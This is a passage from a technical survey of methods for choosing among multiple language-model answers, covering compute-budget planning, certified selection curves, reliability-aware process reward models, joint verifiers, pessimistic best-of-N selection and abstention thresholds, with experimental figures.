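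Iyengar made plans using half of the problems in each test and measured the results on the other half. SPLIT's plans came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, whereas every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest generator lost about 12 points on MATH, because one solution from the 70-billion-parameter model used about as much of the budget as eight from the 8-billion one. When the budget covered only four small-model solutions, it was too small for that rule to make a single attempt, while SPLIT drew three solutions from the small model and reached 36%. Calling nine judges per candidate lost 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA.

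SPLIT can plan well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only needs to rank the plans correctly. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but the plans it chose were only 0.54 points below the best. Most of the error was common to all the plans, and a common error does not change their order.

The best acceptance threshold also depends on the number of candidates. In a programming test, a language model scored each attempted fix. With a single attempt, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes and the system had no other attempt to return. SPLIT used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

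The mathematical tests used a simulated checker and prompted judges, so they don't show how well planning with SPLIT would work when a trained reward model scores the candidates and the one with the highest score is chosen. That case is harder because selection from a large pool depends on the very highest scores, and a pilot of 800 candidates contains few of them.

### Certified selection curves

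A developer can instead measure accuracy at every pool size, plot the curve and choose the size where it peaks. But with 64 noisy measurements, the highest one is probably high partly by luck. The developer can guard against this with a simultaneous band, a set of intervals that has a 95% probability of containing all 64 true accuracies. Separate 95% intervals aren't enough, because some of the 64 are likely to miss the true accuracy. If the band does contain all the true accuracies and each interval extends 3.1 points either way, the pool size with the highest lower end is at most 6.3 points worse than the best size.

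Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculate that a standard fixed design needs 192,000 answers to produce a band this precise for 100 questions and 64 pool sizes. Their own procedure saves answers by covering every question in each round. At 64 candidates, about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer is right comes from differences between questions, and covering all of them in every round removes this source of error. To measure the remaining randomness, the procedure draws two fresh series of answers for each question and checks how often one selected answer is right and the other wrong. It stops testing a pool size once the interval for that size is narrow enough.

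In a new study of 100 questions from mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering, the procedure needed 79,133 answers and cost $1.91, compared with $4.61 for the fixed design. The generator, gpt-6-luna, was right 73.6% of the time with one attempt. With 64 candidates, the majority vote was right 78.7% of the time and the highest-scoring answer 76.7%, while at least one candidate was correct for 96.0% of questions. The score was the average log-probability that the generator had assigned to its own tokens, so a trained reward model could have done better.

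Sarkar and Baichoo also calculated exact curves for 185 combinations of stored answers and reward models or other scorers. The typical curve came within 3.1 points of its best value by 10 candidates, and 126 of the 185 did so by 16. A pool of 10 to 16 candidates is therefore a sensible starting point for many developers, and a larger pool is justified only if there is evidence that it helps.

The certificate covers only the questions in the test. To cover new questions of the same kind, Sarkar and Baichoo add a margin of

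√( log(2K/α) / (2m) )

on each side, where K is the number of pool sizes, m the number of questions and α the extra chance of error. With 64 sizes, 100 questions and α = 0.05, the margin is about 20 points. Reducing it to 3.1 points takes about 4,000 questions. The formula is conservative, but it shows that generating more answers to a short list of questions says little about new ones.

### BetaPRM

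The methods so far treat equal scores as equally reliable. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BetaPRM, a process reward model that also predicts how reliable each of its scores is. It learns from Monte Carlo labels, which are made by sampling completions from a step and counting how many reach the right answer. If 12 of 16 do, an ordinary process reward model learns to output 0.75 for that step, even though another 16 completions might have given 10 or 14 successes.

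BetaPRM outputs a mean μ and a concentration κ, which together describe a beta distribution over the true chance of success. A high κ means that the distribution is narrow. Its standard deviation is

σ = √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) ).

With μ = 0.75, σ is 0.22 for κ = 3 and 0.06 for κ = 47. Training maximises the probability that the predicted distribution gives to the observed count. If 12 completions succeed, that probability is 8% with κ = 3 and 19% with κ = 47. If only 4 succeed, it is 1.9% with κ = 3 and 0.03% with κ = 47. A high κ therefore improves the training objective only where μ is usually close to the observed share of successes.

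A system can use σ to decide where to sample more. It begins with a small batch of candidate solutions and gives each a lower and an upper estimate of its quality. If the leading candidate's lower estimate is above the upper estimates of all the others, sampling stops. Otherwise, the system selects the candidate with the highest upper estimate among the others. It finds that solution's first step with a low cautious score, or its most uncertain step if no score is that low. It then keeps the solution up to that step and generates new continuations from there.

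The tests used problems with images, most of them mathematical. With 16 candidates, selection with BetaPRM was on average 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than selection with a standard process reward model, depending on the base model. Adaptive sampling used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than drawing all 16 candidates and raised accuracy by another 0.7 to 2.0 points. The OlympiadBench percentages are consistent with a set of 150 problems, so a gain of 1.3 points there would be two more problems answered correctly.

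Much of the benefit comes from stopping early. Without it, adaptive sampling did no better than ordinary best-of-16 selection on any test and often did slightly worse, probably because the extra candidates included wrong ones that scored highly. Using the predicted reliability also helped. On MathVerse, with one of the two base models, the full method reached 45.6% with 11.9 million tokens, while a version that estimated uncertainty from the ordinary score alone reached 44.3% with 14.6 million.

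Like other models trained on Monte Carlo labels, BetaPRM can give a wrong step a high score if completions from that step usually still reach the correct answer, and it can assign high confidence to that score. It detected wrong steps about as well as the standard model.

### Scoring all the candidates together

The other candidates also provide evidence about a score. In the example, the 0.91 for 12 looks less convincing once three other solutions agree on 14. Kim and colleagues trained a small reward model, the Multi-Sequence Verifier, on the hidden states of all the candidates. It learns how much weight to give such agreement instead of following a fixed voting rule. One part of the network compares all the answers, another compares only equal answers, and a third processes each answer alone. The model also receives the share of candidates that agree with each answer. It then averages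 its internal scores over equal answers, so all three candidates that reach 14 would get the same probability.

To test whether the other candidates help, Kim and colleagues trained the same network on one candidate at a time. It did no better than a much simpler model that reads only the last token of the answer. With all 64 candidates, the network's Brier score on AIME problems was about half the simpler model's, which means its probabilities were much more accurate. On 134 AMC 12 problems, the full model chose correctly 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best of the alternatives.

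The model was trained on only 224 problems with 64 solutions each. It is also much less sensitive than a weighted vote to errors in grouping equal answers. When a coin toss decided which answers counted as equal, the model's accuracy on Omni-MATH fell from 34.8% to 33.6%, while the weighted vote's fell from 32.1% to 24.6%.

Prompting a language model to read all the candidates and pick one is a slower alternative. With 16 candidates, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator judging its own solutions was right on 35.6% of AIME problems, compared with 46.2% for the Multi-Sequence Verifier. The generator took about 130 seconds to judge each group, compared with 0.006 seconds for the verifier. A stronger judge might choose better. The Multi-Sequence Verifier's advantage is consistent only with about 16 or more candidates.

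### Pessimistic selection

In best-of-N selection, N controls both how many solutions the system examines and how strongly it favours extreme scores. A developer can't increase one without the other. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two with a rule that never trusts the top score completely. A setting β controls the caution. The system finds a cutoff λ for which

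average of max(0, score − λ) over the pool = β,

and then returns a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ.

For the five example candidates, β = 0.05 puts the cutoff at 0.66. Only the candidate that scored 0.91 exceeds it, so the rule returns its answer, 12, as best-of-N selection does. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.54, and the rule returns 12 with probability 74% and 14 with probability 26%. With β = 0.4, the cutoff is 0.19, and the probabilities are 36% for 12, 59% for 14 and 5% for 10.

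The pessimistic rule limits how much selection can favour any one solution. If scores run from 0 to 1, the rule multiplies the generator's probability of a solution by at most (1 + β)/β, or 11 for β = 0.1. If the generator writes an overrated wrong solution once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-N selection with 10,000 candidates returns it 63% of the time, while the pessimistic rule returns it at most about 0.11% of the time, however many candidates it draws. The protection is weaker against common errors. If overrated solutions make up 1.8% of the generator's output, the same factor allows the rule to return one up to 20% of the time.

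Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall from a better selector is at most of the order of

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

Here ε² is the mean squared error of the scores on the generator's own solutions. C measures how rare good solutions are. If a share p of solutions is correct and the comparison is with a selector that always finds a correct one, C equals 1/p. The middle term is the loss from too much caution, and the last term is the loss from too little. Once the pool has roughly 1/β candidates or somewhat more, the bound does not depend on N. Accuracy can still fall as N grows, but not below this bound. The corresponding bound for best-of-N selection contains the term √(N · ε²), which grows without limit as N increases.

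They compared the two rules using solutions generated by Phi-3-Mini. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single attempt. Best-of-N selection used 8,192 candidates, and the pessimistic rule used at most that many.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
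| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 on GSM8K and 4 on MATH, so the only clear benefit is for the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where the pessimistic rule turned a loss into roughly no change. The comparison also favours this rule, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N selection. A smaller N might have prevented much of the loss.

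Huang and colleagues suspect that the gains are small because the tests only mark answers right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-N selection is already close to optimal if N is well chosen. The pessimistic rule therefore mainly protects a developer who has a weak reward model and can't find a safe N. It requires extra sampling and a setting tuned on labelled problems, and its answer can vary between runs on the same pool.

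### Abstaining and asking for a check

Sometimes a system should return no answer. Most of the experiments above count an unanswered problem as a failure, so abstaining can't improve a system's score. In practice, the decision depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −4 and no answer 0, returning an answer is worthwhile only if the probability that it is right is above 80%. If a person can check the problem reliably, and the check subtracts 0.5 from the value of the result, the system should refer every case below 90% to that person. At 90%, the expected value of returning the answer is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, the same as the value with a check, 1 − 0.5.

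A threshold must be applied to the probability that the selected answer is correct, which a raw score may not provide. In the example, the score of 0.91 for 12 and the scores of about 0.6 for 14 cannot all be correct probabilities, since at most one of the answers is right. Kim and colleagues found that the Multi-Sequence Verifier gave more accurate probabilities for its chosen answers than models that score one candidate at a time, so its probabilities are a better basis for a threshold.

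In a pilot, a developer using an ordinary reward model can group the selected answers by score and share of the vote, then measure how often each group is right. The vote share helps because it indicates how hard the problem is. Confirming high accuracy requires many labels. Even if every selected answer in a group is right, the developer must label 59 of them to establish with 95% confidence that the group's accuracy is above 95%.

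A formal checker such as Lean is most useful when a wrong proof would have serious consequences and the problem already has a formal statement. A failed check is less informative than a passed one, because the written argument may be sound even if its translation into formal code is not. Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Some answers can be checked with much less computation. For the cosine problem, a calculator gives −0.883 for cos 568°, 0.883 for cos 28° and −0.883 for cos 152°. The system can substitute 28 into the question and reject all five candidates that end at it, whatever their scores.
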